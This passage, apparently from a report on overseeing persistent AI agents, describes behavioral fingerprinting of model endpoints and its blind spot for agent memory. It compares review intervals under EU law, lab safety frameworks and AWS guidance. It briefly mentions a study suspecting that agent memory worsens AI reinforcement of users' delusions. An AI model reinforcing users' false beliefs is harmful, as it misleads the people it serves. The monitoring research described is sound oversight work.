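Long test conversations are too slow to run every day. *Fingerprinting* is a faster method in which a program regularly sends a model the same short prompts and checks whether the distribution of answers has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends 800 short requests every few hours and combines the evidence over time, much as an e-process does. In trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

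The program also monitored several companies that served the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025 it recorded a change at almost every check of one company's service and no changes in the service run by the model's developer. In December it raised an alarm about a third company. That company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so an alarm can be correct even when nobody has altered the model.

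After each alarm, the program makes the newest fingerprint its baseline. It can then detect the next change, but, as with a rolling baseline, it no longer measures the total change since launch. A firm should keep the first fingerprint and compare each new one with that too.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduce the cost further by searching for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words, so that a tiny change in the model is enough to change which word is more likely. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method had an 87 per cent chance of ranking a model altered by a single training step as more changed than an unaltered one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for each of the inexpensive services they monitored. They could not find suitable prompts for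 about a fifth of the services they examined.

Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model with an entirely different one. Because a change counted only if the answers were stable for at least four days before and after it, the experiment could detect changes only in about the middle 15 days. Eight changes in 53 × 15 = 795 service-days is roughly one per service every 100 days. With so few events, the true average interval could be anywhere from about 50 to 230 days.

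This is the kind of measured rate that inspection theory requires, but it counts changes to the model, whether harmful or not, and omits every other cause of drift. The services were also among the cheapest available, and some of the changes may have had a common cause.

### What fingerprints miss in an agent's memory

A fingerprinting program sends its prompts to the model alone, without the agent's notes. At the accounting firm, it would probably have detected the June model update within hours. It would have missed the assistant's note about appointments in April and the calendar program's new practice of sending invitations in May. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats, so they could not test the effect of memory, which they suspect worsens the reinforcement of delusions.

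Fingerprinting the whole assistant, with its current notes, would not solve this. The notes change almost daily, so the alarm would go off constantly, mostly for useful changes. The program works best as a trigger for further tests. When it reports a change in the model, the firm can run its probes on the latest snapshot of the assistant and on a memory-free copy to see whether the new model treats the old notes differently. The firm should also fingerprint the judging model.

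### The intervals that regulators and companies have chosen

Four kinds of documents recommend or set review intervals for AI systems: the European Union's Digital Services Act, its AI Act, AI laboratories' safety frameworks, and guidance from cloud companies, such as AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*. None of the provisions below justifies its interval with measurements of how fast systems drift, and none expressly requires anyone to examine an individual agent's memory.

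| Rule or advice | What people review | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, transparency reports | Mainly how a very large service moderates content | At least every six months |
| Digital Services Act, risk assessment | Risks that the whole service poses to society | At least yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks |
| Digital Services Act, independent audit | Whether the provider meets its obligations | At least yearly |
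| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance of high-risk systems in use | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no stated interval |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework of May 2024 | Dangerous capabilities of a model | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 | Dangerous capabilities of a model | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
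| AWS | An agent's permissions | Alerts at once, findings weekly, formal reviews according to risk |

The European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first such decision about a chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It made the decision on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The first yearly audit of ChatGPT under these rules is therefore still to come. The auditors could examine whether the memory feature adds to the risks of the service as a whole, but they would have no reason to read what ChatGPT has stored about one accounting firm's clients.

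Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to what a persistent agent needs. Under the 2024 text, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and check that it still meets the legal requirements. A provider could reasonably include the agent's memory in this monitoring. The article leaves the frequency of checks to the provider's monitoring plan, and the amended text gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans.

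These duties will have little practical effect for some time, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that handles an accounting firm's mail would probably fall into neither group. The same law makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for supervising any AI system that counts as a very large platform or search engine, as ChatGPT does.

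The new law also exempts most high-risk systems in use before those dates unless their designs change significantly afterwards. This exemption suits ordinary software better than persistent agents. An agent that enters service in November 2027 could rewrite most of its working instructions by the following summer without anybody changing its design. It is unclear from the European Union's text whether changes an agent makes to itself count as design changes.

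The two laboratory policies set their intervals partly by how much the model has changed, measured in effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as additional computing power. A model that improves quickly therefore reaches its next evaluation sooner. Both companies have revised these policies since 2024. As written, the limits depend on progress in the model, so an agent could work for years on an unchanged model, accumulating notes, without triggering an evaluation. The approach would suit persistent agents if a firm counted tasks, new rules or memory rewrites instead.

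AWS addresses individual agents, whose permissions tend to accumulate as people give them new jobs. It recommends automatic alerts whenever an agent's permissions change, a weekly review of scan findings, and periodic formal reviews by people. It says formal reviews should be more frequent for agents that can alter important data than for those that only supply information. AWS warns against reviewing permissions only once a year or only after an incident, and against using one interval for every agent, but it does not specify how often the formal reviews should happen.

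Matching the audit interval to risk agrees with inspection theory, but a permission review would not have caught the accounting firm's problem. The assistant had been allowed to send mail since January and did so every day, so the scanning software would have found no unused access. The April note affected when the assistant sent mail, and the review does not cover notes.
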